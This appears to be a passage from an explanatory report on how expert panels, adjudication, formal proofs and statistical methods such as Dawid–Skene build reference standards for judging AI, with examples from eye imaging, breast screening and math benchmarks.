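| Majority of the ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |

Voting helped both groups. If the ophthalmologists' misses had been independent, their majority would have caught about 85% of the diseased eyes, so shared misses seem to have lowered the majority's detection rate only slightly. But the reference standard doesn't include lesions that the specialists also overlooked.

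The specialists' majority missed 25 of the 210 photographs that the panel graded moderate or worse after discussion. In 22 of the 25, the majority had seen no retinopathy. Discussion changed the majority's grade on 113 photographs in total and made it more severe on 97 of them. Specialists mostly erred by overlooking lesions, which a colleague who had noticed them could point out.

A specialist also examined why the ophthalmologists' majority grade differed from the consensus on 193 photographs. In 36% of these cases, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the vessels that are often the only sign of early disease. Another 20% involved artefacts, such as a dust spot on the lens that resembles a lesion. In 16%, the disagreement was over whether a red dot was a microaneurysm or a small bleed, which can determine whether the grade is mild or moderate.

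The discussions also showed that the official definitions did not clearly separate moderate from severe disease. The specialists settled many disputes by agreeing on more precise definitions. Some of them had also been applying a different distance rule from the others for a related condition, swelling at the centre of the retina. A majority vote would have hidden this misunderstanding. Afterwards, all three said they had graded more precisely than doctors do in everyday practice.

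These figures somewhat overstate the specialists' accuracy, because the same three people supplied both the individual grades and the consensus. When all three had given a photograph the same grade, that grade became the reference without discussion. The 88.1% is therefore the share of the panel's own final findings that a vote would have caught. A vote would probably have caught a smaller share of all real disease.

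Krause and colleagues then used adjudicated grades to improve an algorithm. They trained it on more than 1.6 million photographs with non-adjudicated grades. The specialists adjudicated only 3,737 others, or 0.22% of that number. The researchers used this small set to choose between versions of the algorithm, for example to decide how detailed the input images should be, but not to train it. Measured against the specialists' consensus, the AUC for moderate or worse disease rose from 0.942 for an earlier algorithm to 0.986. The journal version, *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards* (2018), gives the earlier algorithm's AUC as 0.934.

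The small set does not explain the whole gain. The new algorithm also had more training data, a newer design and sharper images, and sharper images alone raised the earlier algorithm's score from 0.942 to 0.960. Krause and colleagues report no comparison in which only the grades used for choosing differed. They do show that better grades make it easier to see which changes help. When they scored the algorithm against the specialists' majority vote, sharper images seemed to improve detection of mild or worse disease by only about 1%. When they scored it against the consensus, the AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.984. A developer relying on the vote might have decided that sharper images were not worth the extra computation.

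The specialists' discussions can also be used for teaching. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues, 2020), ten less specialised eye-care professionals graded difficult photographs and then learned which ones they had got wrong. Those who could also read the specialists' discussions understood the right answers better, and were significantly more accurate on new photographs for one of four diseases. This is a modest result from a small study, but it reused discussions that had already taken place for another purpose.

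### When panels agree with each other

Meetings of specialists are hard to arrange, so *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019) tested whether experts could settle disagreements without meeting. Five panels of three retina specialists each adjudicated the same 499 photographs. One panel met in person. The other four worked online at times that suited them, and their members took turns reviewing the disputed photographs until the panel agreed. Two of the online panels also filled in a rubric listing the features that determine the grade.

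The remote panels' grades agreed with the in-person panel's, with kappas of 0.948 and 0.943 without the rubric and 0.921 and 0.963 with it. Panels with the rubric needed fewer rounds to agree. This is good evidence that an organisation whose experts live in different cities can use the cheaper remote procedure and get nearly the same grades.

The kappas are high partly because Ali and colleagues weighted each disagreement by the square of its size, so a one-grade difference counts a sixteenth as much as a four-grade difference. Easy photographs probably raised the kappas too. When three specialists labelled 499 photographs for Schaekermann and colleagues' teaching experiment, they agreed on 329 before any discussion.

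High agreement between panels also doesn't show that the panels are right. Each of the five panels consisted of three retina specialists, and all of them looked at the same photographs. If a lesion doesn't show up in a photograph, every panel will miss it, and if specialists learn a mistaken rule in training, every panel will apply it.

Other work found much less agreement between panels. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) had two separate panels of three radiologists look for six kinds of abnormality in 1,100 chest X-rays. They compared the panels' majority votes, their answers after online discussion, and a rule that counts a finding as present if any member sees it. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa, for four of the findings.

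| Finding | Two individuals | Two majority votes | Two panels, any member | Two panels after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

No method was best for every type of finding. Radiologists often overlooked fractures but accepted them almost at once when a colleague pointed them out. For such findings, a majority vote discards the one correct opinion, while the any-member rule keeps it. With cloudy areas, the radiologists could all see the abnormality but disagreed about what to call it. The any-member rule then includes every unusual interpretation, and panels agreed with each other no more than individuals did.

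Most disputes within a panel ended after two rounds of discussion. On one X-ray, some radiologists saw a pneumothorax (air trapped beside the lung) and others did not. Both panels discussed it, and one decided it was there while the other decided it was not. One panel had therefore agreed on the wrong answer, and someone who saw only that panel's result would have had no reason to doubt it.

Consistency may not require a panel. For *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale* (2018), Domalpally, Trane and colleagues had readers with more than ten years' experience grade 129 eyes on a 12-step scale, then had other readers repeat the process. Single reading, majority vote and arbitration all gave weighted kappas above 0.8. Majority vote was the most consistent, but it left 11% of eyes without a usable grade, compared with 1.5% for the other methods, perhaps because three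 readers can easily choose three different steps. Domalpally and colleagues conclude that arbitration should be the gold standard. Their results support arbitration as a practical choice, but they measured repeatability and had no independent evidence of which grades were correct.

### Arbitration between a radiologist and an AI

Following up patients can show what a panel got wrong. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, selected old mammograms from 50,000 women at two London screening centres and knew which women had developed cancer within 39 months. After exclusions, mainly for images the AI was not designed to read, 45,602 women remained.

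The researchers compared the original decisions of two human readers with an arrangement that kept the first reader's decision but replaced the second reader with an AI made by Google. One centre required arbitration only when the two opinions differed, while the other required it whenever either opinion was to recall. The two arrangements produced 8,732 cases for arbitration in total. Twenty-two accredited readers, working in pairs, decided all of them afresh. They looked at the mammograms first and then saw the earlier opinions, including any areas the AI had marked.

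Of the 723 women with cancer, the original screening had found 352. Another 136 had interval cancers, and the next screening found cancer in the other 235. In the table, a case counts as flagged before arbitration if either opinion was to recall.

| | Two human readers: before arbitration | Two human readers: after | Reader and AI: before arbitration | Reader and AI: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
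| Cancers found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All cancers (sensitivity) | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The arbiters correctly overruled the AI on 2,307 of the 3,124 women without cancer whom it had flagged for recall. As a result, the arrangement with AI had about the same specificity as the one with two human readers, although it had produced more false alarms before arbitration.

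Arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage. Before arbitration, a reader and the AI together flagged nearly 10 percentage points more of the cancers than two human readers did. Afterwards the difference was 1.2 points, with a margin of error from −0.7 to 3.2. The arbiters overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. Thirteen of these cancers were found at the original screening, 28 between screenings and 52 at the next screening.

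*Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), Google's own account of the work, is too harsh on the arbiters when it says they "mistakenly overruled" correct decisions in these 93 cases. Independent experts had marked the location of the cancer for 84 of the women. In 36 of these cases, the AI had flagged the right woman but marked the wrong place, so an arbiter who examined the marked spot and found it harmless was right about that spot. In 24, the AI had marked only the cancer. The remaining 24 were mixed, but in most of them the AI had marked the cancer along with other areas. Even where the mark was in the right place, nobody knows whether further tests at the time would have found a cancer, since some tumours may have been too small.

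The arbiters may still have given the AI too little weight. The percentages in the table imply that two human readers had flagged 51 of the cancers that surfaced later, and that arbiters upheld 21 of those flags, or 41%. One human reader and the AI had flagged 124, and arbiters upheld 31, or 25%. Distrust of the AI would explain this difference, but so would misplaced marks or fainter signs of cancer. The study can't separate these explanations because the arbiters knew which opinions came from the AI.

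Information that the AI lacked also influenced the arbiters. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, compared with about half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arrangement. The AI did not use earlier images, while the arbiters could see that a suspicious area had not changed in three years and took this as reassurance. False marks may also have damaged the AI's credibility, as they averaged 1.27 per case among the 93 women, compared with 0.52 among all women with cancer. The software showed no score to help the arbiters decide which mark to take most seriously.

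The AI halved the number of first and second readings for the women it could assess, but raised the number of arbitrations from 3,449 to 5,283. Assuming that one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings, Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by 36% at one centre and 44% at the other. But under the same assumption, their published counts of readings and arbitrations seem to give a saving of about a third at both centres.

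### AI as an extra reader

An AI can also join two human readers instead of replacing one. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on the GEMINI study, which tested this on 10,889 women during routine screening in and around Aberdeen, Scotland. Two readers assessed every woman's images as usual, without seeing the AI's result. If they decided against recalling a woman but the AI recommended it, two or three senior readers reviewed her case with the AI's marks in view.

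The AI sent 1,345 women's mammograms back for this review. The senior readers recalled 55 of the women, and 11 had cancer. Routine screening had found 106 cancers, so the extra step raised detection by about 10%. One in five of the extra recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, about the same as for routine recalls at that centre. Ordinary arbitration had already cleared four of the 11 women. The second panel reversed those decisions after seeing where the AI had placed its marks.

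The senior readers dismissed most flags quickly. They spent 30 seconds or less on 848 of the cases and recalled seven of those women, three of whom had cancer. Their most common reason, given in 54% of dismissals, was that earlier mammograms looked the same. Arbiters in London had also relied on earlier mammograms, and some of the women they cleared turned out to have cancer. De Vries and colleagues don't yet have three years of follow-up, so nobody knows how many of the 1,290 women the Aberdeen panel cleared had cancer.

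The two studies complement each other. Warren and colleagues could count the cancers that arbiters dismissed, but no woman had further tests as a result of their study. De Vries and colleagues did recall patients and found cancers, but they can't yet count the ones they missed.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement tried at a German screening unit. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any case that either radiologist or the AI found suspicious went to a consensus meeting of the two radiologists and a programme director.

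| | GEMINI (Scotland) | German screening unit |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 10,889 | 15,356 |
| Extra cases for the panel | 1,345 | 861 |
| Extra women recalled | 55 | 149 |
| Extra cancers found | 11 | 10 |
| Extra recalls per extra cancer | 5 | 15 |

The German panel had fewer extra cases to consider than the Scottish panel but recalled far more of the women, and found about as many cancers. The AI systems, patients and rules differed, so the table can't show that the Scottish panel had better judgement. The Scottish panel may also have cleared more women who had cancer.

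The German results also show why the human readers were still needed. The AI missed 13 of the 115 cancers, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a type that usually grows more slowly. Counting cancers alone would slightly overstate how well the AI could replace a reader, because the cancers it missed were on average more dangerous than the ones only it found.

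### Dominance and conformity

A panel's discussion can spread a correct observation, but also the opinion of whoever speaks most confidently. *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) reports both effects among experts who classify sleep recordings. In a trial meeting, three technologists mostly argued about the classification rules and what the recording showed. But they also joked about each other's grading style, and the discussion sometimes leaned towards the views of the most dominant member or the one who seemed most expert. The problem persisted in a video call.

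The researchers therefore moved the discussion online. Members used pseudonyms, reviewed disputed cases one at a time, and had to cite a rule for each decision. This prevents a member's fame or forceful manner from deciding a case, but members may still conform. Each can see how the others have voted, and a member outnumbered two to one may give in without being convinced.

Some of the changes in these studies are hard to explain by conformity alone. Krause and colleagues' specialists departed from their initial majority on 113 photographs, which would not have happened if members had simply joined the larger side. In one of Duggan and colleagues' panels, two radiologists had judged a patient's heart to be of normal size, but the third measured its width against the chest and persuaded them that it was enlarged. Panel members can check a measurement or a visible fracture for themselves.

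When panel members have only their impressions to compare, it is harder to tell whether someone who changed their answer was persuaded or just gave in. Organisations can at least record each member's answer before the discussion starts, then check how often the minority's answer prevails and whether one person's first answer predicts the outcome more often than it should. The best test would compare named and anonymous panels on cases whose answers become known later. None of these studies did this, so the case for anonymity rests on the observed behaviour of a few groups and on common sense.

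### Disputes that discussion does not settle

Schaekermann and colleagues divided 36 sleep experts into 12 panels of three. Each panel classified 30-second segments of one patient's night as waking or one of four stages of sleep. The experts disagreed on 4,543 of the 10,349 segments across all panels. After three rounds of online discussion, 1,667 of these disagreements (37%) remained.

Most persistent disputes were about whether a pattern, such as slow brain waves, was present in the recording. Panels whose members had different amounts of experience also had more trouble agreeing. One participant argued that truly subjective cases should be recognised as such, and the researchers agreed.

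This is a serious objection to having panels discuss cases until they agree. If a question has no single right answer, a panel that must agree will still produce a single answer, and later users of the label will take it for a fact. The three psychiatrists who rated chatbot answers about mental health each applied a consistent standard of their own. A developer would have learned from their consensus which standard prevailed, or possibly only which psychiatrist argued longest.

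An organisation can avoid this by recording each member's first and last answers, with their reasons, alongside the panel's decision. Duggan and colleagues did something similar by letting radiologists mark a nodule as uncertain, and their panels often settled on that answer. With such records, a developer can train a system only on cases where the experts agreed, or score it more leniently where they did not.

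Even when a panel records its disagreement, someone must still decide whether to send a woman a recall letter, or whether to release a model. That decision can follow a published rule without hiding the disagreement, for instance that one firm suspicion out of three is enough for a recall. The experts' reasons matter as much as the vote count. Another look will settle a two-to-one vote if somebody overlooked a fracture, but not if the experts disagree on principle.

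## Building a gold standard

Once a panel settles on an answer, other people treat it as the truth. Developers score AI systems against it, and hospitals use it to find out which readers need more training. An answer used this way is called a reference standard, whether or not it is right. The best reference standard available for a task is its gold standard.

A score is most informative when the reference answers don't come from the kind of judgement being tested. If three radiologists supply the answers, a test can show whether a fourth agrees with them, but not whether radiologists in general overlook something. The table ranks common sources of reference answers by how independent they are of the judgement being tested.

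| Source of the answer | Example | What still depends on the experts under test | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later outcome | A cancer that appears within three years of a clear mammogram | Very little | The tumour may have grown after the scan |
| Independent physical test | Biopsy | Who gets the test | Nobody tests the cases that readers passed |
| Formal proof | A proof that a computer has checked | Whether the formal statement is the right one | A correct proof of the wrong statement |
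| Expert consensus | Retina specialists who discuss a photograph until they agree | The whole answer | Shared blind spots, or a panel that has seen the AI's answer |
| Statistical aggregation | A weighted combination of separate labels | The whole answer | Shared mistakes look like reliability |
| Single label | One reader's grade | The whole answer | One person's slips and habits become the truth |

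This ranking is by independence, not accuracy. A biopsy ranks high because it relies on tissue rather than the mammogram, even though pathologists often disagree about atypia.

### Tests that only flagged cases receive

Verification bias arises when the experts' own decisions determine which cases get the better test. In the English trial of reading order by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, only recalled women could have a biopsy, so a woman whose cancer both readers missed counted as healthy. This did little harm there because it affected both reading orders equally, but it is a bigger problem when an AI is compared with the readers whose decisions led to the biopsies.

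In the London study of AI as a second reader, the AI's apparent benefit depended on which cancers were counted. Between them, the two human readers had flagged every cancer found at the original screening, because a woman whom neither flagged had no biopsy. The AI would have seemed to add nothing if judged on those cancers alone. Once Warren and colleagues included the cancers that surfaced later, one reader with the AI was nearly 10 percentage points ahead of the two human readers before arbitration.

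A company that investigates only the AI outputs its evaluators flag has the same problem, but it can remedy this by also examining a random sample of the outputs they passed. Medicine lacks this remedy because no doctor would take biopsies from healthy-looking women to audit a radiologist. Suppose the evaluators passed 9,700 of 10,000 outputs, and a thorough check of 500 of those finds 5 faulty. Then about 97 faults probably got through, although with so few found, the true number could be anywhere from about 30 to 225.

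### When the AI influences the answer key

Incorporation bias arises when the output being tested helps determine the reference. Suppose an AI is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no cases, and a panel working alone would get every case right. If the panel sees the AI's answers first and accepts half of its mistakes, the reference is wrong on 5% of cases and the AI scores 95% instead of 90%. A second AI that is equally accurate, but makes its mistakes independently, scores only 86%.

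Keeping the AI's answers from the panel removes this bias, but it can also make the reference less accurate. In the Scottish screening study, a panel that saw the AI's marks recalled four women with cancer whom ordinary arbitration had cleared. As one compromise, the panel can record its answers unaided, then see the AI's and change an answer only when other evidence supports the change, as biopsies did in Scotland. When the panel has only its own impression of an image to judge by, a developer comparing two AI systems should at least show it both systems' answers without saying which is which.

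### Proofs that a computer has checked

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof if someone writes the statement and its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The reference then need not rely on anyone's opinion of whether the argument holds. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses this check in a test described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The group asked the mathematician Thomas Bloom to choose 68 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. An AI gets credit only for a Lean proof or disproof that passes the check. Epoch AI acknowledges that Lean surely has bugs but expects it to accept a false proof extremely rarely.

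The formal statement is more likely to be wrong than the proof check. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026) describes a test of Aristotle, Harmonic's AI system, on 823 problems from a classic textbook. Aristotle translated the problems into Lean and produced a checked proof for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of the translations meant the same as the problem in the book. Aristotle therefore solved between 65% and 67% of the problems, depending on whether the few without a proof were among the correct translations. A computer can't produce the 67.3% figure, because someone has to judge whether each translation means the same as the original problem.

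An ambiguous source can cause the same trouble. In November 2025, Aristotle proved a Lean version of Erdős's problem 124. In a Lean forum thread, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn and Buzzard, 2025), Kevin Buzzard asked that someone who knew the problem first confirm the formal statement. Erdős had posed the problem in three papers and left out a key condition in two of them. Without that condition, the answer follows from a known result. The proof was correct, but it solved an easier problem than the intended one.

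Epoch AI reduces this risk by fixing the formal statements in advance, so an AI can't translate a problem into an easier one. Fifty of the 68 statements came from a collection that Google maintains. An AI wrote the other 18, and Epoch AI checked them and sought further expert review. Experts still have to read each statement, but that is far less work than reading a long proof.

However, writing a proof in Lean can be an enormous job. An OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, about distances between points, with an 18-page proof. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that Lean's standard library did not yet contain. For most expert work, including reading scans, nobody can write a formal statement to prove.

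### What a noisy reference does to scores

A reference made from human labels contains mistakes that nobody has identified. Suppose an AI is right with probability a and the reference with probability r. With two possible answers and independent errors, as in the earlier formula for agreement between experts, the AI will get this score:

score = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r)

On a yes-or-no question, an AI that is right 95% of the time, scored against a reader who is right 85% of the time, gets 81.5% if their errors are independent (0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15). Another AI that copies the reader exactly, mistakes included, scores 100% but is right only 85% of the time, so a developer who chooses the higher score will choose the less accurate system.

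Noise also makes good and mediocre systems look more alike, even when their errors are independent of the reference:

| Reference is right | Score of an AI that is right 95% of the time | Score of an AI that is right 80% of the time | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 80% | 15 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 77% | 13.5 |
| 85% | 81.5% | 71% | 10.5 |
| 75% | 72.5% | 65% | 7.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

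In the last row, the reference is no better than a coin toss, so every system gets the same score. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that in medicine, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random when the reference answers are very uncertain.

A developer who knows how accurate the reference is can reverse the calculation:

a = (score + r − 1) / (2r − 1)

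For a score of 81.5% and r = 0.85, this correctly gives 95%. For the AI that copies the reader, it gives 121%. A result above 100% is impossible, which shows that the errors are not independent. If the errors overlapped less, the result would be believable but still too high.

Researchers can also judge people and AI systems against the same imperfect reference. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) leaves out one of three dermatologists at a time and compares that person with the AI models. This requires knowing who made each diagnosis. The researchers started with 318 cases that all three dermatologists considered gradable, but could reconstruct the separate diagnoses for only 78. The comparison is fair to both sides, but the dermatologists had been less confident about those 78 cases than about the other 240.

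### Errors in tests written by experts

FrontierMath is a set of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted to test AI systems. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check the flags. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports a higher final count. The new version of 12 June corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and dropped 12, a total of 42%, leaving 338 in the current set.

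Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all the models' scores rose but their rankings stayed similar. We would expect this if the errors were unrelated to any particular model. These problems have many possible answers, so an AI that solves one correctly is very unlikely to match a wrong answer key by luck. If all the faulty problems had had wrong keys, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58% on the old version. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main set of the new version. Ranking models by their old scores would have introduced little error, but using those scores to judge how close AI was to mastering the problems could have been badly misleading.

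Correcting a test can also leave many of its questions unresolved. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 difficult questions from many fields. Experts accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 marked as uncertain. Some repairs affected only the explanation, which doesn't count towards a model's score. GPT-5.2's score rose from 33.4% to 43.3% on all text-only questions, and from 14.4% to 52.5% on those whose wording or answer had changed. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions made up about a quarter of the text-only set.

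The audit was more conclusive in some fields than in others. Among the mathematics questions that the experts had not accepted unchanged, they judged 37% of the answers wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they could not decide about roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers.

Some of the errors also look more like ambiguity. In one technique, a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. One question was how often the target accepts a proposal if the two models are identical. The original answer was slightly less than always, because the hardware may round numbers differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always, which is correct in theory. The original answer is defensible for real computers, and a better question would have specified theory or practice.

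AI models also helped with the audit, which creates a risk of incorporation bias. Reviewers saw whether several leading models, given eight attempts at each question, reached the official answer, and models could suggest repairs. Reviewers were therefore likely to look more closely at an official answer the models did not reach than at a wrong one the models also gave. Experts made the final decisions, and most corrections may well be right, but part of the gain in scores could come from this uneven scrutiny. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, though the Qwen model with published figures gained 8.2 points, about as much as its competitors.

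### Estimating answers and error rates together

An organisation that has only labels can improve on a majority vote by giving more weight to the better evaluators. But it needs the right answers to find out who is better. The Dawid–Skene algorithm, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, estimates the right answers and each evaluator's accuracy together.

Suppose three evaluators, A, B and C, judge 1,000 outputs, half of them faulty. A is right 95% of the time and the other two 70%, but nobody knows this. On average, they would produce the counts below. The last column gives the algorithm's final estimate.

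| A | B | C | Outputs | Estimated chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Flags | Flags | 235 | 99% |
| Flags | Flags | Passes | 105 | 95% |
| Flags | Passes | Flags | 105 | 95% |
| Flags | Passes | Passes | 55 | 78% |
| Passes | Flags | Flags | 55 | 22% |
| Passes | Flags | Passes | 105 | 5% |
| Passes | Passes | Flags | 105 | 5% |
| Passes | Passes | Passes | 235 | 1% |

The algorithm can start by treating the majority's answer as the truth. A agrees with the majority on 89% of outputs, and B and C on 79% each. Next, it uses these rates to work out how likely each output is to be faulty. When A flags an output and the others pass it, the odds of a fault are

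(0.89 / 0.11) × (0.21 / 0.79) × (0.21 / 0.79) ≈ 0.57

The output has a 36% chance of being faulty, so the majority's judgment that it is sound still stands, but with much less certainty. The algorithm then re-estimates the evaluators' accuracy, counting each such output as 36% faulty and 64% sound. It repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

| | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B and of C | Chance of a fault when only A flags |
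|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 89% | 79% | 36% |
| Second round | 88% | 75% | 46% |
| Third round | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| End | 95% | 70% | 78% |

The algorithm identifies A as the best of the three because B and C disagree with each other more often than either disagrees with A. By the end, it uses A's answer even when B and C both disagree with A. Its answers are right 95% of the time, compared with 89% for the majority vote. The full algorithm also estimates the share of faulty outputs and gives each evaluator separate rates for missed faults and false alarms. In this example, those two rates are equal.

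All of this assumes that, for any given true answer, the evaluators' mistakes are independent. If C copies B, the two agree on every output, and A agrees with them on 68%. The algorithm would then estimate that B and C are never wrong and that A is right only 68% of the time. Its own answers would be right 70% of the time. Real experts seldom copy each other, but two who learned the same mistaken rule would produce a weaker version of the same error. Including some cases with known answers gives some protection, because B and C would get about 30% of those wrong.

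### Keeping a distribution of answers

Like a majority vote, Dawid–Skene assumes that each case has one right answer. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid reducing experts' opinions to a single label. Their AI models classified photographs of skin problems into 419 conditions. For each case, several dermatologists listed the conditions they thought possible, usually with the most likely first.

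The standard method gives a condition one point for each first place, half a point for each second place, a third of a point for each third place, and so on. The condition with the most points becomes the single label, which doesn't show how close the result was. In one close case, six dermatologists mainly disagreed over whether a spot was a haemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels, or a melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Three put haemangioma first or joint first, while two put melanoma there, but melanoma appeared on five of the six lists and haemangioma on four.

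Stutz and colleagues instead used the lists to estimate how plausible each condition was and how uncertain that estimate was. They drew 1,000 sets of plausibilities consistent with the lists, scored the AI against the most likely condition in each set, and averaged the results. For the spot, one AI model offered three possibilities, which included haemangioma but not melanoma. It got credit in 70% of the sets under one statistical method and 52% under another. A second model included both conditions and got credit in at least 99%. If haemangioma had been the only accepted answer, the two models would have scored the same.

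The most likely condition was substantially uncertain in at least a quarter of cases. An AI's overall accuracy could differ by up to 4% between the most and least favourable draws, so a smaller difference between two AIs may mean little. When Stutz and colleagues required each AI to name the two or three most likely conditions, rather than just include the top one, scores fell sharply and the ranking of the AIs changed.

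The results depend on how much the researchers trust the dermatologists. Their method has a setting for this, and they tried a range of values because nobody knows the right one. Setting trust to unlimited removes the uncertainty by construction. The method also can't recover a condition that every dermatologist overlooked. It measures how much the experts' disagreement affects a score, but doesn't capture all the uncertainty about what the patient has.

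Reducing experts' opinions to one label can also make an AI's stated certainty misleading. Stutz et al. (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, adjusted a system to list enough skin conditions to include the answer 72% of the time. When they used labels from a vote for this, the lists covered the experts' actual answers about 10% less often than intended.

### Testing the evaluators

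Cases with trusted answers can also show how well the evaluators are doing. Everyone who reads screening mammograms in the UK must take part in the PERFORMS scheme. It offers two 60-case sets a year, with many more difficult cancers than ordinary screening (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance*). According to *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, experienced radiologists help choose the cases, and the organisers mark each cancer's position using the biopsy report. In 2023 an expert rechecked the marks for all 328 cancerous areas.

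The evidence that PERFORMS accurately reflects how people read in practice is weaker than Chen, James and colleagues (2019) claim. Their paper, *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?*, compared 447 readers' test scores with three years of their screening records. It divided the readers into four groups by whether their cancer detection and recall rates in practice were high or low. Readers who did poorly on both sensitivity and specificity in practice had significantly lower test scores than those with high sensitivity. But the published statistics imply that the four groups account for only about 4% of the variation in test scores.

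The true link between test scores and real-life performance is probably stronger, because the screening records are noisy too. A reader with 5,000 cases a year sees about 130 cancers in three years, so chance can move her detection rate by about a sixth in either direction. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *The relationship between breast screening readers' real-life performance and their associated performance*, mention an earlier regional study that found a strong correlation for cancer detection. A low test score is therefore a reason to look more closely at a reader's work, but it is not enough to judge her by.

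A test set with many cancers also gives a poor estimate of how many cancers a reader misses at work. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists missed far more cancers among ordinary patients than in the laboratory, where half the cases were cancers. Readers may still rank similarly in both settings, even if all of them miss more in practice.

Test scores can also reflect how readily a reader flags cases rather than how skilled they are. *Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection* followed 41 readers. Readers whose detection rate in practice rose more tended to have higher sensitivity on the test (correlation 0.69) but lower specificity (−0.53). Readers who flag more cases would show both patterns. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether taking the test caused the improvement.

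Planting known cases in ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did, avoids some of these problems. An organisation can do the same with AI by adding outputs with known faults to an evaluator's queue. The evaluator may be told that this happens, but not which outputs are planted. Someone must remove the planted outputs before anyone acts on them.

Planting more faults gives a more precise estimate of an evaluator's catch rate, but it also makes faults more common than in her normal work, which might make her more alert than usual. Suppose she checks 1,000 outputs a month and about ten are faulty. Ten planted faults would double the prevalence, and if she caught seven of them, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Estimating it to within ten percentage points either way would take about 80 planted faults. Putting them all into one month's work would raise the prevalence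 to about 8%. Spreading them over eight months, or over eight evaluators if only the team's average matters, would keep it at about 2%.

Planted faults also have to resemble the ones that evaluators miss. A bug that someone inserts in five minutes may be easier to spot than one that arose naturally. Faults that earlier evaluators missed and someone found later are better test material, as interval cancers are for radiologists. But somebody did eventually find these faults, so a good catch rate on them is weak evidence of how well evaluators would catch the kind that nobody has noticed yet.

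## AI-assisted grading

Experts who sit on panels and check reference answers have less time for ordinary cases. An AI that does part of the grading can free some of that time. How much time it frees and which faults it misses depend on the job it is given, and researchers have tested four such jobs.

| Role of the AI | What people still do | Faults most likely to get through |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts cases by risk | Read all cases, or only the risky ones | Those in cases the AI rated as safe |
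| Acts as one of two readers | Give the other reading and settle disagreements | Those both readers miss or the arbiters wrongly dismiss |
| Points out flaws or evidence to a human judge | Make every decision | Those the AI doesn't mention |
| Scores alone against an expert rubric | Write the rubric and check samples | Those the rubric leaves out or the AI can't recognise |

In the London screening study, an AI was one of two readers, and arbitration removed most of its advantage. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a French variant in which the AI rereads only mammograms already classed as normal or benign.

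### Sorting mammograms in the MASAI trial

The best evidence on sorting comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI support. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the AI determined whether one radiologist or two would read each examination and helped them detect cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

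| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
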